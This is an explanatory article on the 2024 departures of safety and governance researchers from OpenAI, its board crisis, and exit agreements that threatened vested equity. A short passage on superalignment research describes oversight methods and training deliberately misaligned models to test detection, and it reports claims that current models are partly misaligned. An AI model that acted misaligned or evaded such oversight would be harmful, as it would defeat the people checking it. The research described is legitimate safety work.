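# The Departures of Safety-Minded Staff from OpenAI in Spring 2024

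## OpenAI's safety and governance staff before the departures

Between February and May 2024, a group of employees who worked on the risks of advanced AI left OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Some left before Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two heads of its best-known safety team, and others left alongside them. The group included William Saunders, an alignment researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher. OpenAI had hired these people to study dangers that its own leaders described in public, so outsiders wanted to know why they were leaving. Exit agreements kept some of them from explaining why for weeks or months.

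### What OpenAI was building, and why it studied the dangers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its Charter, a short statement of principles, gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that did most paid jobs better than people, with little supervision, would meet this definition whether or not it thought like a person. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page on OpenAI's website in April 2024, describes AGI more loosely as AI systems "generally smarter than humans".

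In the Charter, OpenAI also says that its primary duty is to humanity and promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. People who joined for the mission therefore had a written standard to hold the company to.

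Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib calls a system misaligned if it does not reliably act in ways that promote human intentions and well-being. He writes that every advanced system of the time, including GPT-4, was misaligned to some degree by that standard, and that the harm was limited only because the systems were still mediocre at dangerous things.

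The main technique in use was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as they can tell a good answer from a bad one. A reviewer can check a summary of a news story, but may have no way to check a long, intricate computer program for a hidden flaw. OpenAI conceded in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that people would be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so its current techniques would not scale. It thought such systems might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

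Governance and policy researchers study how a company should judge whether a model is fit for release, what governments should require of AI companies, and what happens when competitors skimp on safety. Even a perfectly aligned model would leave these questions open, because its owner could still misuse it or gain too much power through it.

OpenAI's leaders argued that all this work belonged next to the most capable models. *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and credits OpenAI's best safety work to access to its strongest systems. The Charter similarly argues for staying at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. In effect, safety researchers helped a company that was speeding up the technology in exchange for access to models, computing power and some say in how the company used them. Some staff had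 already rejected this bargain. In 2021, former OpenAI employees, several of them safety researchers, founded the rival company Anthropic. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) describes Anthropic as the creation of seven former OpenAI leaders.

### The superalignment team

OpenAI announced the superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Its leaders were Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Leike, the company's head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, by which they meant AI well beyond the AGI described in the Charter.

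In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the month the superalignment team launched, Leike explained that the team grew out of the "scalable alignment" half of OpenAI's earlier alignment team, which worked on problems that did not exist yet. The other half, "practical alignment," worked on the company's current models, mainly GPT-4. After ChatGPT became a large product, the practical work spread to many other teams and came to occupy perhaps hundreds of people.

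Leike put the team at about 20 people in July 2023 and thought it might reach 30 by the end of the year. In August he repeated the figure of 20 to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also runs a podcast, and said that OpenAI probably had more than 100 people working on alignment if one counted everybody working on human feedback. Both numbers are fair, but losing five people is serious for a team of 20 or 30 and much less noticeable in a group of more than 100. Most of the larger group's work also improved the product, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep funding it, whereas the smaller group worked on alignment for systems that nobody had built yet.

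Its plan was to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then to run a great many copies of it. Leike doubted that the human team would ever exceed 100 people, because he expected the AI researchers to supply most of the labour. Before anyone could trust such a system, the team had to learn how to train it, how to check the result, and how to find out whether the checks worked. Several lines of research followed from this:

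- **Scalable oversight** uses AI to help people judge AI. One model might write a critique of another model's output, for instance, so that a human reviewer sees flaws that would otherwise slip past.
- **Generalization** research asks how a model behaves on tasks nobody can supervise, after training on tasks that people can. In one kind of experiment the researchers split a set of problems into easy ones, which a small model already got right, and hard ones. They then looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy across the whole set.
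- **Automated interpretability** uses AI to search the inside of a model for signs of trouble, which its answers alone might not reveal.
- **Adversarial testing** means training misaligned models on purpose and seeing whether the team's methods catch them.

On the AXRP podcast, Leike described the pressures a team like his might face. In his example, a finished model seems probably safe, but a few experts are still worried, and each week of delay costs the company something like a billion dollars. The experts ask for another week, their tests are inconclusive, and they ask for one more. Leike wanted to become very good at measuring alignment so that the argument would be based on evidence. He also wanted independent auditors to examine OpenAI's models, because he thought his team was badly placed to do so as part of the company.

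### The 20% pledge

When OpenAI announced the team, it also publicly promised computing power, or "compute", the specialised chips and running time that AI research uses. It wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Commentators often shortened this to a fifth of the company's computing power, which is a larger promise.

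The pledge was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike said on AXRP that this total included both the compute the company could already use and the compute it had on order. He called the pledged amount "really a lot" and believed it was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made. But the amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total compute had later grown tenfold, the pledge would have come to 2% of the new total. The announcement also gave no timetable within the four years. It dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, with the new team as the "chief basic research bet" and other teams expected to contribute. The announcement therefore did not establish how much compute the superalignment team should have had in any particular month.

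Leike described the team's strategy as turning compute into alignment. More computing power would produce better critiques, more thorough searches inside the models and, eventually, more automated researchers. He said the pledged share had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but leave the company enough to keep training leading models. He allowed that his team might need much less, or might have to ask for more, which he was optimistic about getting. The pledge became an early test of whether the company would back safety work when that work competed with products for the same chips. Half a dozen people familiar with the team later told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised amount.

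### Governance and policy researchers

OpenAI's governance and policy staff worked on nearer-term problems and closer to the company's decisions. Leike said in 2023 that the governance team's work included figuring out how to evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities, meaning the harm it could do by itself or help someone do. Kokotajlo's job was scenario planning, according to his biography for National Whistleblower Day. A scenario planner writes out possible courses of events, such as a rapid series of increasingly capable models, and considers what choices the company and governments would face.

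Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he led the Policy Research team and then the AGI Readiness team. He gave the fullest account of the company's policy research in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published when he left later in 2024. He credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave before its public release. He also credits them with driving the first several system cards, the documents OpenAI publishes with a new model to describe its tests and known risks.

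The policy researchers also published on the effects of language models on society, on how governments might regulate the most capable AI, and on compute governance, the idea of steering AI through the chips it needs. Chips suit that purpose because officials can detect and count them, can deny them to a buyer, and need to watch only a handful of suppliers. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, testified at a 2026 trial that the team worried especially about concentrations of power, in which a few companies would control a disproportionate share of AI capability (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

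Much of this influence took the form of advice. Brundage describes his last role as advising OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. OpenAI also reviewed what its staff published. Brundage thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write the company's rules, but by the time he left he found the limits too restrictive. An adviser needs someone who will listen and has the power to act, and at OpenAI that meant the chief executive and, above him, the board.

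### The board as a check, and the crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's legal structure gave its board unusual power. A nonprofit controlled the company that sold the products, and most of the nonprofit's directors had no financial stake in the company. As Salib explains, their primary duty was to pursue safe AGI rather than returns to shareholders. They could dismiss the chief executive or declare that OpenAI had attained AGI, at which point Microsoft, its largest investor, would lose any further right to the technology.

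Staff heard about this structure often. In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Campbell, tried to support OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's plan to change its structure. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reports that they recalled executives stressing the nonprofit's control and said many people joined because of the mission. According to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit*, the former employees wrote in their brief that chief executive Sam Altman told a company meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight put safety ahead of profit. They had taken a side in the lawsuit, but their recollections fit what OpenAI was telling the public about itself.

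On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Helen Toner, a director, later testified to "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said the decision began with concerns Sutskever confided to her. Sutskever, also a director, had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he had been weighing his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Employees protested the dismissal, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sided with Altman. Sutskever then signed a letter calling for Altman's return, which he said he did to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, left the board. Altman disputes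 their account. He testified in 2026 that "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The investigation produced no written report, according to Tech Brew, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The firm's explanation is compatible with the former directors' complaint that they could not rely on what Altman told them. A board in that position can oversee very little, including safety. McCauley testified that she doubted the board was exercising meaningful oversight just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

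Employees who had counted on the board learned that it had the formal power to fire the chief executive but could not make the decision hold. Most of the directors who had tried were gone. Campbell testified that she worried their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". In March 2024 Altman regained his board seat, and three new directors joined with backgrounds in philanthropy, corporate law and consumer business. The board also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, though much the same leadership remained in charge. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* quotes Toner and McCauley's broader conclusion that self-governance of the kind OpenAI had tried "will not suffice", even with every advantage.

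Sutskever and Leike both resigned on 14 May 2024. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024), Sutskever said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. Leike explained his resignation on 17 May, writing that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". News emerged the same day that OpenAI had dissolved their team and was folding its work into other research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

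## Who left, when and on what terms

At least nine people whose work concerned the risks of advanced AI, including Sutskever and Leike, left OpenAI between November 2023 and late May 2024. The table shows eight of them roughly in order of departure, with Ryan Lowe last because the lists that name him give no date. The dates for the others are all in 2024.

| Name | Role at OpenAI | Left | Exit became public | Resigned or dismissed | Reason given at the time |
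|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Alignment researcher, superalignment team | 15 February | Early May | Resigned | None; he answered "no comment" |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher, superalignment team | April | By 12 April | Dismissed | Leaking, according to press reports; he gave his own account on 4 June |
| Pavel Izmailov | Researcher on reasoning, with time on the superalignment team | April | By 12 April | Dismissed | Leaking, according to press reports |
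| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | By 18 April | Resigned | Yes, briefly: he had lost confidence in OpenAI |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Governance, policy and legal work | April | On published lists by mid-May | Resigned | No complaint; he wanted an independent role |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-head of superalignment | 14 May | 14 May | Resigned | A new personal project |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-head of superalignment | 14 May; last day 16 May | 14 May | Resigned | Not at first; yes on 17 May |
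| Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher | Gave notice 14 May | 22 May | Resigned | Yes, when she announced it |
| Ryan Lowe | Alignment researcher | Between November 2023 and mid-May 2024 | On published lists by mid-May | No report of a dismissal | None known |

By 22 May, three of the nine (Kokotajlo, Leike and Krueger) had publicly tied their resignations to worries about how OpenAI handled risk. Saunders explained his departure later. OpenAI had fired two others, and the rest either gave no reason or gave one without criticizing the company.

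The reported departure dates mark different events. In a post quoted in The Mainstream's *Policy researcher Gretchen Kruege exits OpenAI citing concerns overs transparency*, Krueger gave the date she handed in her notice, so she may have stayed on for some time afterwards. Leike resigned on 14 May but worked until 16 May, according to the Milwaukee Independent. O'Keefe's departure is dated only to the month, which Gizmodo's *Cullen O'Keefe* took from his LinkedIn profile. Forum users found that Izmailov's profile gave May as the end of his job, although news of his firing had come out in April. A notice period would explain the difference.

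The table stops in May. More staff left over the summer, as Fortune reported in August.

### Months of departures that surfaced in May

Five of the nine had left by the end of April. Saunders left in February and first mentioned his resignation about eleven weeks later, in a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. People who followed such forums could see by 18 April that Kokotajlo had left. O'Keefe wrote that he was continuing his work elsewhere, and his departure became known mainly through lists that journalists and bloggers compiled in mid-May.

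Those lists appeared because Sutskever and Leike had resigned. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* records that OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on its own blog, which gave reporters a reason to ask who else had left. The next day Fortune listed Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Saunders alongside the two leaders and described an apparent hollowing-out of the safety team. Readers who first heard of the matter that week learned of a February resignation, an April firing and two May resignations together.

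Krueger announced her exit on Wednesday 22 May, eight days after Sutskever and Leike had announced theirs, so the short news item *Another OpenAI departure signals safety concerns* presented her as sharing the concerns of two men who had quit the week before. But she had given notice a few hours before she heard about their departures, and she wrote that she had made the decision independently, according to Business Insider. The news item also said that both men had left citing safety concerns, though only Leike had.

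The exits look less like a walkout when listed by date. One person resigned in February, two resigned and two lost their jobs in April, and three more gave notice or announced their exits on 14 May. The exits may still have had a common cause, since people can reach the same conclusion in different months, but the dates rule out that everyone left in response to Sutskever and Leike.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

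Aschenbrenner trained as an economist and graduated from Columbia University at 19. He then worked for the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. He joined the superalignment team in 2023. Most outlets called him a researcher, but the New York Times called him a technical program manager.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Its source was one person with knowledge of the situation, and it said it was unclear what the two had leaked. Hemmadi (2024) covered the firings on 12 April in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* and got no immediate response from OpenAI. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* added that the firings followed an internal investigation,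 but this detail also came from The Information. Several outlets therefore ran the story that month based on a single unnamed source.

At least one detail changed in retelling. Gizmodo's *Leopold Aschenbrenner & Pavel Izmailov* reported that the two men had leaked to journalists, and credited The Information. Aschenbrenner said the recipients were researchers outside the company whom he had asked for comments. Readers will probably judge leaking to journalists quite differently from seeking comments from researchers.

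Aschenbrenner gave that version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 4 June. By his account, the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the preparedness, safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He wrote it in 2023, a couple of months after the superalignment team launched, and sent it to three external researchers for feedback. He says he checked it for sensitive material first and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. It still contained a link to internal slides, but outsiders could not open the link.

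Aschenbrenner says that sharing safety ideas in this way was normal at OpenAI at the time. He says that when he pressed the company to identify the confidential information, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was hardly a secret, because the superalignment team's public deadline fell in 2027. The deadline gives his argument some support, since a deadline for solving a research problem suggests when a company expects to need the solution, but a company might still want to keep its internal planning date for AGI private.

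He also said that in 2023 he wrote a memo in which he called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of its model weights and key algorithmic secrets "egregiously insufficient". Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying for its development. By his account, he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

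He says he learned within days that the leadership was very unhappy about this, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. The human resources department gave him a formal warning. He says someone in the department told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

The events that led directly to Aschenbrenner's dismissal began in spring 2024, when he spoke with a lawyer. He recalls the lawyer asking for his views on AI progress, how secure an AGI project should be and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the November 2023 board crisis. The company then spoke to some of his colleagues and searched his digital records, where it found the document. He says he was told the security memo was the reason "this is a firing and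 not a warning".

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI also had smaller complaints. One was that he had been unforthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received the document. He replies that the document was more than six months old, that he had written it in a day, and that it was a Google Doc he had shared openly from his work account. Another was that he had discussed his view that AGI would end up as a government project with outsiders, including someone at a think tank, in ways the company disliked.

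Aschenbrenner's claim is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. He told Patel that the leaking allegation was only about the brainstorming document. On his account, the earlier warning over the memo made the penalty heavier but was not the stated offence. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* put the memo in its headline.

He also accepted some of the blame, telling Patel that he had ruffled feathers, had probably been annoying about security and had not always been diplomatic. He thought OpenAI would have been within its rights to say that they disagreed about the company's direction and should part. Former colleagues gave mixed accounts of him in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025). Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, praised him for taking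 up a stalled proposal to watermark ChatGPT's output, which would make AI-written text easier to identify. A current OpenAI researcher was alarmed by how ready he was to anger his superiors.

### What OpenAI disputes

OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked about the interview in June. A reply appeared the following month in a New York Times article, which The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. According to Goldman, OpenAI also denied that the concerns Aschenbrenner took to the board led to his departure, and it disputed his account of how he came to leave.

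Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for firing him, and OpenAI denies that it was. Bourgeois's statement did not address the warning from human resources, the lawyer's questions or the contents of the shared document, so the public has only Aschenbrenner's word on these points. OpenAI's claim that the memo was irrelevant likewise rests on its word alone. A copy of the written warning or the dismissal letter could settle much of this, but neither side has published one.

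The New York Times found support for the background to Aschenbrenner's story. Two people familiar with the matter told the paper that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an employee forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer or partner information had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual. The paper also reported that Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo after the breach.

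His account doesn't quite fit the timing of the hack. He says he wrote the memo a few weeks before the incident, but the hack took place several months before OpenAI announced the superalignment team. He may have joined the company before the announcement, or he may have dated the incident to when he heard about it. Either way, the article confirms that the breach was real and that he took his concerns to the board, but it does not show why OpenAI fired him a year later.

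Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the interview in *OpenAI #8*, noted that it gave only one side of the story, but argued that if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, the leaking charge was a pretext. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner just before his "cliff", when a new employee's first equity vests. He told Patel that OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed an exit agreement, and that he refused in order to keep his freedom to speak. Mowshowitz suspected that the company had fired him before the cliff to gain leverage, though only the timing supports that suspicion. Aschenbrenner remarked that attaching conditions to a severance payment might be different from attaching them to equity already earned.

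A separate allegation about Aschenbrenner's discretion surfaced in 2025. Several researchers told Goldman that at a holiday party he had told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many graphics processors OpenAI owned. Two said they had overheard the remark. Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied the exchange through spokespeople, and Goldman reports that it had nothing to do with the firing. The allegation is therefore weak evidence about the events of April 2024, though it does show that some colleagues thought he was careless with company information.

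Aschenbrenner's later career makes him harder to group with the other safety-minded staff who left. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI was close and that the United States had to stay ahead of China and secure its laboratories. He launched a hedge fund based on the same forecast, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. One former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people who worry about existential risk think he "sold out". His complaints about OpenAI mostly concerned theft by foreign states and broken commitments, and he continued to call aligning superhuman systems a solvable problem.

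### Pavel Izmailov

Far less is known about the dismissal of Izmailov, whom The Information described as a researcher who worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. OpenAI's July statement and Aschenbrenner's account to Patel covered only Aschenbrenner's case, so neither explains what Izmailov supposedly leaked or to whom.

Neither of Izmailov's own biographies mentions that OpenAI dismissed him. *Keynote 6* (Izmailov, 2025), a speaker's biography for a conference workshop, says that he contributed to OpenAI's o1 reasoning models and worked in the superalignment team on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. His personal page lists posts at New York University and Anthropic. According to forum users who followed his profiles, he named Elon Musk's company xAI as his next employer for a time, then replaced it with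 Anthropic.

He discusses OpenAI in the podcast episode *The Evaluators Are Being Evaluated*, which includes a segment on his path to the superalignment team and another comparing the cultures of OpenAI, Anthropic and academia. But the public case against him still rests on an allegation relayed by one anonymous source. That report does not suggest that he had objected to OpenAI's handling of safety. He appears on lists of departing safety researchers because he had worked on the superalignment team and lost his job at the same time as Aschenbrenner.

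### Cullen O'Keefe and Ryan Lowe

O'Keefe left after more than four years on OpenAI's governance team to become director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, which studies the legal questions raised by advanced AI. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that he was still pursuing safe and beneficial AGI, "but now in an independent role".

Some coverage grouped O'Keefe with staff who left in protest. Salib's essay in Lawfare names him and Kokotajlo together as governance staff who had recently quit, then gives Kokotajlo's statement that he had lost trust in the leadership. O'Keefe had not said that he felt the same, though readers could easily assume he did. An exit agreement does not explain his silence, because he stated that he had no non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post that tracked which former employees were free to criticise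 the company, lists him and Krueger among those without such an obligation. The post does not establish whether they had refused to sign the agreement or had never received it.

One small piece of evidence points the other way. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* found that O'Keefe's name is missing from an early copy of the November 2023 staff letter that called for Altman's return. The names of Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders and Kokotajlo are also missing. But that copy had 702 signatures and the final letter had 738, out of about 770 employees, so around 36 of the roughly 68 people missing from the early copy must have signed later. Aschenbrenner has confirmed that he never signed, but the early copy proves very little about O'Keefe, and an employee could have declined to sign for reasons unconnected with safety.

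The simplest reading is that O'Keefe changed jobs within his field. He was free to criticise OpenAI's conduct but gave a different reason for his move. He may still have had private misgivings, and preferring independence can reflect some doubt about working inside a company.

Even less is documented about Lowe's departure. He was an alignment researcher, and when Leike resigned, Lowe wrote publicly that he was grateful to have worked closely with him. The statement gives no date or reason for Lowe's own departure.

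### Two lists of seven

Two lists from May 2024 have the same total but different names, also because of O'Keefe and Lowe. Vox's Sigal Samuel, in *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, counted at least five safety-conscious employees, besides Sutskever and Leike, who had quit or been pushed out since November. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* names these employees, including O'Keefe. Shakeel Hashim, the journalist who writes Transformer, circulated the same seven names.

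A blogger then replaced O'Keefe with Lowe on Hashim's list, which kept the total at seven. He reasoned that O'Keefe's policy and legal work did not make him a clear case of a safety employee.

| Name | Fortune, 15 May | Vox, as given by The Decoder | Amended list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leike | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saunders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
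| Aschenbrenner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Izmailov | No | Yes | Yes |
| O'Keefe | No | Yes | No |
| Lowe | No | No | Yes |
| Krueger | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **5** | **7** | **7** |

The two totals match because the blogger started from Hashim's names and made one substitution, so they are not independent counts. Together, the lists contain eight people, and Krueger, who announced her exit after they appeared, makes nine. Whether O'Keefe or Lowe belongs on the list depends on what it is meant to count. A count of alignment researchers should include Lowe but not O'Keefe, Kokotajlo or Krueger, who worked on governance and policy. A broader count of everyone whose job concerned the risks of advanced AI could include all of them. The Decoder's headline about researchers lost from safety teams only loosely describes a list that includes a governance specialist and someone who was working on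 reasoning when he lost his job.

Others who left in the same weeks but appear on neither list include Chris Clark, OpenAI's head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives; Sherry Lachman, its head of social impact; and Diane Yoon, its vice president of people, in charge of personnel. Some commentators took their exits as a sign of wider trouble at the company. Most lists omit them because their jobs did not involve research or policy on AI risk, and none of the three had publicly linked leaving to it. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who also left after the board crisis, is usually omitted too, because his reputation came from building AI systems and teaching others how they work.

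## How exit agreements kept former staff silent

For years OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. It told them that if they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

### What an employee agreed to

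OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs), contractual rights to a share of the company's future profits. Employees held their units through holding companies called Aestas. Aestas, LLC (2023) warned on the cover of its agreement with unit holders that it "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to do so. In practice, employees could cash out their units only in a tender offer, when OpenAI let them sell to investors. A sale in February 2024 valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), so units earned over a few years could be worth millions of dollars.

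Units normally vested over four years, with a quarter of the grant vesting on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly instalments after that. At most companies, a person who leaves keeps whatever has vested. Under OpenAI's equity papers, however, a departing employee had to sign a general release of claims within 60 days of leaving, or the company would cancel all their units, including the vested ones.

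A new employee had little reason to worry about a general release, in which people normally give up the right to sue over past problems such as unpaid wages or discrimination. But the Aestas agreement called for a release in a form acceptable to the company, and employees saw the text only when they left.

People who resigned in 2024 received a short letter from OpenAI (2024) and a longer contract headed "General Release". The letter repeated the 60-day condition. The contract waived legal claims, including claims about retaliation and whistleblowing, and restricted what the employee could do and say afterwards. The employee agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also protected the company's officers, employees and investors, and had no end date. It made no exception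 for criticism based on public information, so a former researcher who criticized one of OpenAI's published safety papers might have broken it.

The employee also had to keep the terms of the contract secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and claim damages and legal fees. The letter gave the employee 60 days to sign a release, but the contract became void after seven days.

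Employees who signed the agreement kept only the units that had already vested. For most people leaving OpenAI, refusing therefore meant risking pay for work they had already done. Companies often offer departing staff extra money for their silence instead, so a person who declines is no worse off than before.

The promise of silence may well have been unenforceable. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and a former employee could argue that OpenAI had given nothing new. OpenAI could reply that the units had carried the 60-day condition from the start, so keeping them was a real benefit. The employee could answer that the condition mentioned only a release of claims, and that OpenAI had not asked them, when they joined, to give up the right to criticise it. Labour law might also have helped some former employees. The National Labor Relations Board had severely restricted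 such clauses in severance agreements the year before, although its ruling did not protect supervisors (IT Brew, 2024).

But few people would want to test these arguments with most of their savings at stake. Anyone who had signed would also have had to take the dispute to a private arbitrator in San Francisco and pay OpenAI's legal fees if they lost.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher joins OpenAI with a grant of 4,800 units and resigns after exactly three years. The amounts in this example are invented. She earned 1,200 units on her first anniversary and 100 a month for the next 24 months, so 3,600 have vested. She loses the other 1,200 when she leaves, whatever she signs. At the $500 a unit that investors paid in the last tender offer, her vested units are worth $1.8 million on paper. That is six times her annual salary of $300,000, and it depends on what she does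 next.

| Her choice | What happens to the units | What she may say |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and stay quiet | She keeps all 3,600, but gets cash only if OpenAI admits her to a tender offer | Nothing disparaging, for life |
| Sign and later criticise OpenAI | OpenAI can try to recover the $1.8 million in units, plus damages and legal fees | She has broken the contract |
| Refuse, and OpenAI cancels the units | She loses $1.8 million | She can criticise OpenAI but must still protect its confidential information |
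| Refuse, and OpenAI bars her from tender offers | She still has $1.8 million on paper but cannot sell | The same as if OpenAI had cancelled the units |

After signing, she still depends on the company to let her sell her units. If OpenAI lets her sell a third of them at the next tender offer, she receives $600,000 before tax and must be invited to later offers before she can sell the other $1.2 million. Under the Aestas agreement, the company's manager decides who may take part in each offer, how many units they may sell and at what price. She therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even in matters the contract does not cover.

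The agreement also lets the company buy out a former employee at any time, without her consent, for the "Fair Market Value" of her units. If that value were $50 a unit instead of the $500 investors had paid, she would receive $180,000 for units she had thought were worth $1.8 million.

Most people in her position would probably sign, because the freedom to criticise a former employer is worth little to them in money and most researchers never expect to need it. The public has more to lose, because it hears from people who are free to praise OpenAI but not to criticise it.

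### How the agreements came to light

After Saunders wrote "no comment" on LessWrong, several readers there guessed, before any newspaper did, that a contract prevented him from explaining and that he could not mention the contract either.

Daniel Kokotajlo could explain more because he had refused to sign. In another LessWrong thread, the user simeon_c suggested that donors who fund AI safety work might replace some of the money he had lost. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but had probably been worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. He had wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he wanted to say and was a little afraid of media attention. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

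Some readers found this hard to believe. One thought he must mean unvested equity, which people lose by quitting anyway. That reader reasoned that companies usually pay departing staff extra to sign an exit agreement. Another guessed correctly, but with little confidence, that OpenAI had tied vested equity to a secrecy agreement.

On 17 May, when many people were wondering why so few former employees would talk, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that she had seen the exit agreement. She wrote that it banned criticism for life and threatened vested equity, and that former employees would break it merely by acknowledging that it existed. The text of the 2024 release is slightly narrower, since it forbids only disclosing the terms. This made little difference in practice, because anyone who explained their silence by mentioning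 a non-disparagement clause would have disclosed one of them.

Her second article for Vox, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. She found that OpenAI had sent two former employees exit papers that expired after seven days. One asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. When the other asked for two more weeks, OpenAI warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that it was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

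Most former employees gave in and signed, according to Vox. After one refused to sign and went to a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he would be unable to sell them at future tender offers unless he signed. He would still have owned the units, so the company could have carried out this threat and truthfully said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

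### OpenAI's replies and the executives' signatures

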